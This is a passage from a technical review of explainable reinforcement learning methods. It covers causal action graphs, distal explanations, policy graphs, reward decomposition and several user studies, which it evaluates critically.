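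This is a better result than saliency maps had in Pac-Man, where they made no significant difference to next-action prediction, though the games are different. It makes sense that a graph would help, because someone who knows that the agent needs supply depots for its army can guess its next action from a clip with few depots and many barracks. Participants did only slightly worse on the new combinations of chains, so they were probably doing more than recalling earlier answers.

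The experiment can't show which part of the explanation helped. The causal groups saw a picture of the graph, a sentence and the agent's goal, while a statement that an action is likely to increase one variable may not mention a goal. A group that saw only the sentence would have shown whether people need the picture.

On five-point scales, participants rated causal graphs as significantly more complete, more sufficient in detail and more satisfying than relevant variables. Those who saw causal graphs didn't report significantly better understanding than either comparison group, even though they were better at predicting what the agent would do. Their trust in the agent didn't change significantly on any of the four measures (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). Madumal and colleagues suggest that people need more interaction to develop trust, or that the agent was not a trustworthy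 player.

A later experiment gives weaker support. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a study in which 90 people predicted actions in three scenarios built with StarCraft, and each person saw a different kind of explanation in each scenario. In the ordinary game, people were right 53% of the time with causal explanations and 38% without any. In a rescue mission, the figures were 71% and 62%. In a building task shared with the agent, where participants had to choose their own next action, they were 50% and 46%. Accuracy was higher with causal explanations in all three scenarios, but only the first difference was significant (p = 0.019), and a t-test on the same comparison fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

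Neither study tested whether people could identify the agent's goal. A fair test would be hard with these explanations, because each answer names the goal. The ends of the graph show which rewards exist, but the graph gives no weights, so it doesn't show whether the agent prioritizes destroying units or buildings. Reward bars give information about this priority.

### Learning the graph from data

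A person has to understand the environment already to draw an action influence graph. That is feasible for a simplified strategy game, but much less so for a power grid or a hospital. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and Saulières identifies the handmade model as the shortcoming of their work.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience instead. They record the state and action at each step and what follows. They then test every possible arrow with the question of whether an input still helps to predict a result once all the other inputs are known:

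u_i is a parent of v_j if v_j depends on u_i given all the other inputs

These tests remove many misleading links. In StarCraft, for instance, the number of supply depots rises as the game goes on, but time doesn't help predict the next count if you already know the current count and what the agent is building. When Yu and colleagues left out the tests and relied on a neural network's attention weights alone, the network linked supply depots to time.

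The tests produce one graph for all actions. To find which arrows matter for a given action, Yu and colleagues train a network whose attention weights depend on the action, and keep the arrows with weights above a threshold. They then simulate several steps ahead, with the agent's policy choosing the later actions, and highlight every path that leads to a reward. The method also works for continuous actions, such as the engine thrust of a lunar lander.

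The method was tested on a StarCraft task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every marine it produces within 15 minutes. The chain for building a supply depot matched the rules of the game, in which the agent needs depots before it can build barracks and needs both to produce marines. In a separate test environment with deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies. Learning a different graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and using attention weights alone recovered 90.0%.

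A learned graph can only include what the agent has tried. In the marine task, the graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent hadn't tried building more workers often enough for the link to appear in the data. In the lunar lander task, no arrow led to coming to rest. They attribute this to a lack of suitable experience too, but they also conclude that coming to rest was not important to the agent. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a missing arrow could mean that the agent ignores something or that the data contain too few examples of it.

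*CausalXRL* departs further from the original design by removing actions from the arrows. It argues that an arrow can't belong to a single action in a game where a player moves many units at once, so its graphs connect counts of units and buildings directly. For each pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how much a change in one affects the next change in the other while the rest stay fixed. The graph includes an arrow if the 95% interval of the estimates excludes zero. In a small strategy game with 14 variables, this method took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two standard methods that use independence tests.

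The arrows that appear in a graph depend on the interval the researchers choose. With a looser interval of 90%, a graph for the strategy game MicroRTS included arrows from a base to workers and from barracks to heavy units. Both reflect rules of the game, but they disappear at 95%. At 99%, the arrows between one player's heavy and ranged units disappear too. The paper's main example relies on those arrows, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off in what the agent produces. One expert initially thought the two arrows contradicted each other and needed the experimenter to explain them.

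In that study, eight experienced strategy game players answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the causal graphs, but only four of eight when they could look back through the game and see the importance of each feature. The researchers call the result exploratory, and the questions may have favoured the graphs. One question asked which unit type would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and arrows between unit types almost show the answer.

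Other attempts have less evidence behind them. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent learned a structural causal model alongside its policy. The resulting explanations varied 82% less across similar states than random explanations did, but random explanations are a weak baseline.

These methods also need people to choose the variables, although they learn the arrows between them. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft observations to six quantities and left details such as where to place a building to simple rules. *CausalXRL* has experts propose variables, argue over them and vote. The choice matters because an explanation can only include causes that are variables in the graph.

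### Why an action is good and why the agent chose it

Even a perfect graph of the game might not explain why the agent chose an action. The equations describe how the environment responds to actions, so they show why an action is good, but the agent may have chosen it for other reasons. Madumal and colleagues raised this objection to their own method in their follow-up paper.

A StarCraft agent might build a supply depot every two minutes, whatever the state of the game. A user who asked why would get the same chain as before, from depots to army units to destroyed buildings. The chain would be plausible and true of the game, but it would not be why the agent built the depot. A user looking for faults would be worse off than with no explanation, because the chain would make the agent seem to have a good reason for its choice.

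The automatic test gives some idea of how serious this problem is. It predicts actions without consulting the policy, by assuming the agent will do whatever the equations favour. These predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft, so the explanations at least usually gave reasons for actions the agent would take. In BipedalWalker they were right about 57% of the time, and the same explanations would be much harder to defend. But even high accuracy can't prove that the reasons match, since the agent may choose the predicted action for a different reason.

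Yu and colleagues offer a partial answer by training the agent with the same causal model that explains it. The agent practises in games that the model simulates, and in their experiments it learned about as well as with models that connect every variable to every other. If the model has no link from workers to money, the explanations leave that link out, and the agent can't learn from simulated practice that workers bring in money. But the policy is still a separate neural network that doesn't use the graph when it chooses an action.

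*CausalXRL* builds its graph from replays of the trained agent, so the arrows reflect the rules of the game as well as the habits of both players. An arrow from barracks to ranged units may exist because barracks can produce them, because this agent tends to produce them, or both. *CausalXRL* presents the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and doesn't claim to recover its internal reasoning. In the small strategy game, the graphs predicted 86.0% of the agent's actions, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, the tree predicted 94.1% and the graphs 91.4%. These tests covered only states in which the graph showed at least one cause of the action.

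Wang and colleagues put the policy itself into the causal model. Instead of attaching actions to arrows, they make the action a variable, with arrows leading to it from every feature of the state. In their example, an agent decides how much to water a crop, given the humidity, the crop's weight and the sunlight. To measure the importance of humidity, they change it by a small amount δ, recalculate everything that depends on it, and see how much the watering changes:

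importance = |new action − actual action| / δ

The recalculation includes indirect effects. Humidity affects the crop's weight, which also affects how much the agent waters. A method that changes only the humidity reading would miss this indirect effect.

When the agent has only a few actions to choose from, a small change often leaves its choice the same, so the measured importance is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the change in the Q-value. This measure has the same weakness as a saliency map of the Q-value. For example, pests can lower the Q-value without changing how much the agent waters.

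This answers the objection more directly than the other approaches, but the scores show which parts of the state led to the action, as a saliency map does, and no longer show what the action leads to. A person must still supply the arrows between the features, and Wang and colleagues tested the scores only in simulations. Madumal and colleagues responded to the objection with the distal model, which keeps the chain of consequences and adds a decision tree that imitates the agent's choices.

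## Graphs that show what the agent will do next

An explanation from an action influence graph gives the immediate effect of an action and the reward at the end of the chain, but not the actions the agent will take in between. Someone working alongside the agent may most need to know those actions. Madumal and colleagues included them after studying how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words.

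### What people mention when they explain an agent

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which 30 people watched agents play StarCraft II. Ten saw causal explanations, ten saw explanations based on the current state and action, and ten saw none. In each of eight rounds, participants predicted an agent's next action and then wrote their own explanation of its behaviour. The researchers tagged the ideas in these 240 explanations. Participants most often mentioned actions and features of the game, such as supply depots, followed by later actions. One participant, for example, wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks".

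Madumal and colleagues connect this to *opportunity chains*, a psychology term for sequences in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident the next day. In StarCraft, building barracks enables the agent to train marines. They call the enabled action the *distal* action because it comes later. But the task may have encouraged people to mention later actions, since they wrote their explanations on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next move.

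### The three parts of the model

The first part is a small decision tree that imitates the agent. It learns from the states and actions recorded while the agent was training, and it has as many end points as the agent has actions. To explain an action, the program follows the tree's branches to that action and collects the conditions along the way.

Some of these conditions may be unrelated to what the action achieves, so the explanation keeps only those on the causal chain from the action influence graph. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot when it has 4 army units and 1 barracks, and the tree checks both numbers. The chain from supply depots to destroyed units and buildings passes through army units but not through barracks, so the explanation mentions only the 4 army units and the goal.

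To answer a "why not?" question, the program moves a value just across one of the tree's thresholds and checks which action the tree then predicts. In one example, an agent with 3 barracks builds a supply depot. With 1.99 barracks, the tree predicts that the agent would build barracks instead, so the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99. An agent can't have 1.99 barracks, but a user can see from that value roughly where the agent's choice would change.

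The third part is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. It predicts the distal action from the recent states and actions. The explanation includes this prediction only if the predicted action belongs to the causal chain of the current action.

A user might ask why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks. The causal explanation is that training a marine gives the agent more army units, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer army units than the optimal 18 and that training a marine enables an attack. The source of the 18 is unclear, because the accompanying calculation gives 10 army units in the actual state and 5 in the alternative.

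The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the causal equations did in all six test environments. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.4% in StarCraft and from 56.9% to 68.0% for the simulated two-legged robot, but only from 72.1% to 72.8% in LunarLander. This partly answers the objection that the equations describe the game and not the agent. But the tree is still a stand-in for the agent, and its training data may include moves from before the agent had learned to play well.

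### The study of 90 people

The 90-person study that compared causal explanations with none also tested distal explanations. Its adversarial scenario was the ordinary game. In the rescue scenario, the agent had to find a missing unit and fly it home. In the collaborative scenario, participants and the agent were on opposite sides of a map and had to build a series of structures that led to an elite unit. Participants chose their own next action in this scenario.

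There were four questions per scenario, each with three actions and "I don't know" as options. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | Distal | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60% | 53% | 38% |
| Rescue | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| Collaborative | 81% | 50% | 46% |

The paper's table gives two values for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, 53% in one row and 50% in another. The reported test statistics match 53%, so the 50% is probably a misprint.

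Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario (p < 0.001). The gains over causal explanations in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.297) and the rescue scenario (p = 0.095) could be due to chance, although 30 people per combination is too few to rule out a modest benefit. People also rated distal explanations higher on all four qualities in the collaborative scenario, on one in the adversarial scenario, and on none in the rescue scenario.

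Madumal and colleagues do not establish why distal explanations helped so much in the collaborative scenario. One plausible reason is that the task is an opportunity chain. The structures must be built in a certain order, and a person can only help if they know what the agent is preparing to do. But the distal explanations also differed from the causal ones in that their reasons came from the tree and included numbers. Testing a group that saw the tree's reasons without the distal action would have shown which change mattered. The method still depends on a hand-drawn causal graph.

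### How a policy graph groups states

A distal explanation covers one later action, whereas a policy graph covers everything the agent does. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build what they call an abstract policy graph from a record of the agent's steps and its estimates of how good each state is, without a causal model. Each node groups states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow has a probability.

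The algorithm first discards recorded steps in which the agent did something its current policy would not do. It sorts the rest by action, so the motorway agent would start with up to five groups. It then looks for yes-or-no features that divide a group into states of different value. For feature f, the score is

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the group's states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. The algorithm takes the group with the largest score, ignoring the sign, splits it on that feature, and repeats until all scores are below a threshold. Topin and Veloso reason that two states with similar values probably lead to similar futures.

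This score can miss rare but important features. If half the states in a group have a feature and it changes the average value by 4, the score is 2. If only one state in a hundred has it, the same change gives a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in their experiments, the algorithm wouldn't split the group by the rare feature, even if that feature were an obstacle in the road.

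Once the groups are final, the algorithm counts the recorded steps between them:

P(i → j) = steps from group i to group j / all steps from group i

Take a two-lane motorway and an agent that prefers the right lane. With made-up figures, its graph might have four nodes:

| Node | Situation | Action | Where the car is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left lane, no gap on the right | Idle | A 40%, B 60% |
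| B | Left lane, gap on the right | Lane right | C 70%, D 30% |
| C | Right lane, clear road | Faster | C 80%, D 20% |
| D | Right lane, slower vehicle close ahead | Slower | C 50%, D 50% |

In a drawing, arrows would run from A to B, from B to C and D, and between C and D in both directions. A, C and D would each also have an arrow back to itself. A user who finds the car in B can see that it will move right and then either accelerate (70%) or brake (30%). The chance that it will be braking one step later is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 29%.

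### Reading one decision from the graph

A policy graph summarizes the whole policy, but it also gives local explanations. The program finds the node that contains the current state and lists the features it used to separate that node from the others. For B, these are the left lane and the gap on the right. If either changed, the car would belong to a different node and behave differently. A vehicle far behind makes no difference, so the explanation leaves it out.

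Topin and Veloso checked these lists in an artificial production task, where an agent makes items out of other items and the features that matter are known. With records from 10% of the states, the method correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With records from 80%, it was correct 98.7% of the time.

### What the Markov assumption loses

Multiplying the probabilities along a path relies on the *Markov assumption* that the next node depends only on the current node, and not on which state within that node the car is in or how it got there.

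It often does matter. Suppose half the recorded moments in D involve a vehicle about to pull away, and the other half involve a long queue. Half of all steps from D then lead to a clear road, and the graph correctly shows 50%. But it also implies that the chance of staying in D for three steps in a row is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The true figure is about 50%, because a car stuck in the queue stays stuck. Splitting D into these two situations would solve this, but only if the features record the difference and the agent's values reflect it.

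In the production task, the graph predicted later actions correctly every time when each action had only one possible outcome. When chance affected the outcomes, accuracy fell steadily as the graph predicted further ahead. Topin and Veloso consider this decline acceptable because it was never abrupt. In return, the graphs stay small. As the number of possible states grew from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items in the task.

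### Tests of policy graphs with users

Topin and Veloso reported no results from users but wrote that a study was under way. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) later tested Topin and Veloso's graphs alongside a new kind. CAPS groups the states with a clustering algorithm and balances the graph's accuracy against its size. A person supplies phrases such as "moving left quickly", and CAPS labels each node with the phrases that are true of enough of its states.

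The test used Mountain Car, a game in which a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Online workers saw one frame of the game, with or without a graph, and had to predict the car's next action. Before predicting, those with a graph picked the node that matched the frame and then saw the correct one. The comparison included the graphs by Topin and Veloso and an older kind by Zahavy and colleagues that illustrates its nodes with pictures.

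| Graph | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso, no labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues, pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS, text labels | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports that 80% of people with CAPS graphs got both answers right, compared with 10% of those using the next best method. Those figures come from the 20 people in each group who took longest. Among all participants, the figures are 70% and 16%.

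With three possible actions, guessing would be right about a third of the time. People without a graph were right only 3% of the time, presumably because they expected the car to drive straight towards the goal. People with the unlabelled graph were right 28% of the time, which is a large improvement but no better than guessing. Only one of these 39 people could find the car's situation on the graph, which isn't surprising because its nodes have no descriptions. The study compares labels more than ways of grouping states.

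The next action also appears on the graph, so the question tests whether people can find the right place and read what is there. Among those who found the correct node on a CAPS graph, 32 of 36 gave the correct action. This ability is useful, but the StarCraft studies tested a different one, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new clips.

In a second study, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) gave students CAPS graphs that also showed how many steps remained and how likely the agent was to fail. When asked what the agent would do at a particular node, 98% answered correctly for Mountain Car and 96% for a simple grid world. The study had no group without a graph. After students also tried "what if?" questions, their confidence rose in 48% of cases and fell in 18% for Mountain Car,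 and rose in 29% and fell in 20% for the grid world.

How the nodes are formed also affects readability. Saulières warns that minimizing the graph without considering the user may merge states that a person would regard as different, which can make even a small, accurate graph confusing.

### Explaining a team of agents

Policy graphs become much larger when several agents act together, because each node has to describe all of them. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), the graph for three rescue robots had 63 nodes and 577 arrows. Users therefore don't see the graph itself. They get a short summary of the mission and answers to questions, both produced from the graph.

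For the summary, a program finds the most probable path from the start to the end of the mission. It gives each arrow with probability P a length of −log P. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest one, which a standard algorithm can find. A chart then shows which robots complete each task and in what order.

To answer a question such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program separates the nodes in which the drone does so from the rest and looks for the shortest logical rule that tells them apart. With the basic version of this method, the answer included the irrelevant detail of whether a ground robot had detected the fire and omitted that the drone needs a ground robot's help. Boggess and colleagues improved the method with filters that use knowledge of the tasks to select the relevant robots and features.

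A study with 116 people tested both outputs. On average, participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. They answered 5.2 of 6 correctly with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Both differences were significant. The charts and animations showed the same path through the same graph, so presentation made a large difference, as it did in the CAPS study.

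### Robots that decide separately

The 2022 method assumes that one joint policy controls the whole team. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), each robot has its own policy and sees only what is nearby. The robots share no clock, so the records may not show which of two tasks came first.

The researchers represent this with a *Hasse diagram*, a graph whose arrows show only the known order of tasks. The program goes through each robot's list of completed tasks and draws an arrow from each task to the next. If two robots complete a task together, their lists share that task's node. The program then removes arrows that repeat what a longer path already shows. For example, if robot 2 completes task A and then joins robot 4 for task C, while robot 1 completes task B alone, the graph has an arrow from A to C but none between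 B and C.

From diagrams of many missions, the program answers three kinds of question and uses "may" where the order is unknown:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 2 and 4 complete task C? | Both must take part and task A must be complete; task B may also need to be complete |
| Why don't they complete task C when only task A is complete? | Task B may need to be complete |
| What do the robots do after task C? | They complete tasks D and E, and may complete task B |

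The diagrams can't justify the word "must" because they record only the order in which the robots did things. If the robots always happened to complete A before C, the answer would present that order as a requirement. Answers can also contain too many uncertain conditions. In a warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

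In a study with 20 people, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with a separate policy graph for each robot. But the researchers had converted the Hasse diagrams into a table of which robots did what and a list of rules about the order before showing them to participants, so the result doesn't show that a drawn graph helps. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

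Another 21 people did significantly better with the new answers to all three types of question ("when", "why not" and "what") than with answers that merged the robots' separate policy graphs, and they rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the merged answers left out uncertain conditions. For one question, participants had to select every task that *could* follow another, and the new explanation listed those tasks. The "why not" questions were closer to a prediction task because participants had to use the explanation of a failed rescue on one map to judge whether a robot would succeed on another.

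## Videos, predicted rewards and text as explanations of where the agent is heading

Policy graphs need human-readable features or labels, which are hard to obtain when an agent's only input is a screen. A short video, a forecast of the agent's rewards or a sentence about its choice can be made without these. In 2025, Towers and colleagues compared such explanations with saliency maps in a study of goal identification, where people say which goal an agent was trained to pursue.

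### Videos of similar past decisions

A *Dataset Similarity Explanation* is a clip of what the agent did in an earlier, similar situation. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, describes the procedure. A program first records the agent playing, frame by frame. To explain a new frame ô, it converts the frame into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and looks for the recorded frame with the closest embedding:

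i* = argmin_i ‖E(o_i) − E(ô)‖

Here o_i is a recorded frame and E computes a frame's embedding from the activations inside the agent's network. Two frames therefore count as similar if the network processes them in similar ways, even if they look different to a person. The program then plays the 50 frames that followed the match, which takes five seconds. To show a second possible future, it excludes the frames around the first match and searches again.

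The method needs no causal graph, no retraining and no simulator that can start from the current state. But the clip shows a different occasion from the one being explained. A slightly closer ghost could make Pac-Man go the other way, and a viewer can't tell from the clip whether it would. The match is also likely to be worst in unusual situations, which are often the ones people want explained.

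In an early test, 26 students rated how well they thought they could predict the agent's next action from different explanations. These clips averaged 3.5 out of 5, two kinds of saliency map averaged 2.5, and a version of the clips with a handwritten description of what the agent was doing averaged 4.0. Nobody checked whether the students could actually predict the next action.

### The next 40 rewards

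A Q-value adds up all future reward, so it doesn't show when the reward will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split it by time step. Their *temporal reward decomposition* replaces the Q-value with a list of the next N expected rewards and a remainder for everything later:

q(s, a) = (E[R₁], E[γR₂], …, E[γ^(N−1)·R_N], E[γ^N·R_(N+1) + …])

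The entries sum to Q(s, a), so the agent can still choose the action with the highest total.

In their example, a drone can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
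| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down because it would reach most of the coins sooner than the chest. The two Q-values don't show this difference in timing.

To learn the list, the network needs N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one. After each step, training moves the list towards a target built from the reward just received and the list q′ for the best action in the next state:

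target = (R₁, γq′₁, γq′₂, …, γq′_(N−1), γ(q′_N + q′_rest))

Each prediction moves one place along, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next action. The last two entries merge into the new remainder. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce the right list, presumably because many lists have the same sum.

They retrained existing Atari agents, which took about seven hours on one graphics card, and the retrained agents scored about as well as the originals. But a developer who does this gets an explanation of the retrained agent, which may not make every choice the original would have made.

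The list works well as a bar chart. With N set to 40, the chart for one Space Invaders frame had a peak every eight or nine steps, because the agent can only shoot an alien every so often. Training capped rewards at 1, so in that game a bar of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a reward at that step. The later peaks were lower and wider because their timing was less certain.

Subtracting the lists for two actions shows what the choice between them changes. In a frame from Seaquest, firing brought a reward slightly sooner than doing nothing. The two lists were the same after that, so the agent would lose almost nothing by waiting. Towers and colleagues also computed a gradient-based saliency map for single entries in the list. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the next reward and the bricks for the reward 40 steps away.

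The chart still doesn't show what each reward is for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides the expected reward by both time step and type. On the motorway, this would show whether a tall bar for the right-most lane represents reward the car will collect now or only after several more lane changes.

For people who don't know what an expected reward is, Towers had the language model GPT-4o summarize the 40 predicted rewards in a sentence. Towers instructed it to describe the pattern, ignore values close to zero and follow two short examples. Adding a description of the game's rewards produced sentences about bricks and aliens instead of numbers, while adding the picture of the game made little difference. The summaries can be misleading. For one Breakout frame, the highest predicted reward was 0.27, or a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that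 step, but GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence".

### Four agents in Ms. Pac-Man

For the goal identification study, Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of four reward functions:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot, usually every two or three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost, usually every 20 to 30 steps |
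| Survive | +0.5 for every step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive |

An energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them. The last agent moves towards the ghosts unless they are blue. Towers and colleagues included it to test whether people would recognize behaviour that makes no sense under the game's usual rules.

Each of 100 participants recruited online saw a frame from the game with one explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanation was a pair of similar videos, a chart of predicted rewards with a one-sentence summary, a SARFA saliency map (which marks what favours the chosen action over the others), or text that named the agent's next action. A program only has to look up the action with the highest Q-value to produce the text, such as "Pac-Man will move left."

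Every participant answered four questions with each type of explanation, in random order. There were 20 frames, chosen because they differed from one another and because the choice of action mattered in them. With four goals and four explanations, this made 320 questions, and five people answered each one. The middle columns give the number of correct answers out of about 100:

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
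|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar videos | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Text naming the action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

If the 400 answers for each explanation were independent, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 21% and 29%. Text and saliency maps both fall in that range. With the videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine for predicted rewards, eight for text and five for saliency maps. Guessing would produce about five such people.

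Even with the videos, people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts pills and ghosts slightly more often (46 times) than they identified it correctly. This is probably because Pac-Man can hardly reach a pill without eating dots on the way, and five seconds of video may not show which it is after. In 28 cases they thought the agent trying to lose a life was hunting ghosts. Both agents run towards ghosts.

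### Why predicted rewards gave away only one goal

The predicted rewards worked well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. When participants saw predicted rewards, they chose "lose a life" 75 times, and 51 of those answers were correct.

The other three goals should also produce distinctive patterns: frequent peaks for dots, a few scattered peaks for pills and ghosts, and a flat row of equal bars for survival. Participants evidently didn't connect these patterns to the goals. They mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating one 42 times and identified it correctly only 27 times. Several commented that the chart was hard to interpret. The charts probably contained enough information to identify the goals, at least when the agent's forecasts were accurate. A developer who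 knows the reward functions might do much better with the same charts, but the study didn't test this.

The 46 correct answers for the surviving agent with text are probably not a similar success, because people who saw text chose "survive" for 36% of all questions, whichever agent they were judging. For the dot-eating agent, they chose it 41 times. They seem to have preferred a goal that makes sense for Pac-Man when they learned little from the text. In nine of the 20 frames, agents with different goals also had the same best action, so people could not use the text to tell those agents apart.

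### Wrong answers with saliency maps

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal:

| Actual goal | Most common answer | Times chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | 30 | 27 |
| Pills and ghosts | Survive | 33 | 21 |
| Survive | Pills and ghosts | 33 | 27 |
| Lose a life | Eat dots | 37 | 16 |

Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map can only reveal a goal if people associate that goal with the same objects the network uses for it. Someone who sees bright dots on the map will naturally assume the agent is trying to eat them. But the network might respond to the dots for another reason, perhaps because they show which parts of the maze Pac-Man has already visited. Viewers would then reason sensibly to the same wrong answer.

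This explanation fits the agent trying to lose a life, where the wrong answer was more than twice as common as the right one. For the dot-eating agent, the difference between 30 and 27 is too small to need explaining. The answers for the other three goals are close to an even split, so people may have been guessing. The study is therefore good evidence that these maps didn't help people identify goals, but only weak evidence that they consistently misled people.

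Two participants gave a simpler reason in their comments, which was that a still heat map doesn't show movement.

### Confidence without accuracy

After each question, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They also rated how well they understood each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers | Correct among these | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
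| Similar videos | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text naming the action | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |
| Predicted rewards | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |

People thought they understood the text almost as well as the videos, but they were right about half as often with it. They rated predicted rewards lowest for understanding, but their answers with them were the second most accurate. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. "Very confident" answers based on text were right 21% of the time.

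People may have been rating how easy a sentence such as "Pac-Man will move left" is to understand. They could understand it and still not know why Pac-Man was moving left. This could be worse for a developer than a confusing explanation, because a confused developer has a reason to keep looking.

### What the study could not test

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses. Each participant answered only four questions per explanation, which is too few to judge any one person well. Participants answered comprehension questions at the start but had no attention checks later, and their average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to about 15. Most people spent between three and six minutes on all 16 questions, while almost everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%. Some participants found the instructions confusing or the pictures too small. The text explanations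 sometimes named a direction blocked by a wall. The agents also made mistakes, which would make their goals harder to recognize, especially from a clip. All four agents played the same game.

The task also favoured explanations that show behaviour over time, since a single move is often compatible with several goals. If Towers and colleagues had asked people to predict the next action instead, those who saw the text would have been right every time, and the videos would probably have come second. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how useful these explanations are for other tasks.

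The task is still fair, because developers do need to know what an agent is trying to achieve. But the videos may have won only because no other condition let people see the agent play, rather than because they worked as explanations. No group watched a plain five-second clip of what the agent did next from the frame in question. If people did as well with that clip, there would be little reason to search for similar past decisions when a simulator is available. A better test of the other explanations would show everyone the clip and then add a map, a chart or a sentence.

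Showing the future is evidently not enough by itself. The predicted rewards covered 40 steps and the videos a similar number, 50, but the videos were far more effective. People can recognize a chase in a video, but they have to work out which game events a row of bars represents.

### Text that says which rewards matter

The text in the Ms. Pac-Man study stated the agent's action but not the reason for it. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, by Alabdulkarim, Riedl and colleagues, describes how to generate sentences about which sources of reward attract or repel the agent. A user who expected a different action asks why the agent didn't take it, and the answer compares the agent's route with the one the user expected.

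The method trains an extra network, called an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The predictors learn from the same steps as the agent but have no effect on what it does. For source c, training moves the prediction towards

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_a′ U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from that source on this step and s′ is the next state. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so U_c measures how strong an influence is and not whether it is good or bad.

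To answer a question, a simulator runs the agent's route and a second route that begins with the user's action. The program averages each influence along both routes and puts the clearest differences into a template. In one example, an agent goes down and around a wall although the way up looks shorter. The explanation is that going up would take it near stairs it could fall down, and going down feels safer.

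Because the formula takes a maximum, each predictor's value is calculated as if the agent will head for that predictor's source from the next step on, even if the source is a flight of stairs. A high value therefore means that the stairs are within easy reach, not that the agent is likely to fall. An agent that always walks past them safely would still get a warning, whereas reward bars that follow its actual policy would show almost no expected loss.

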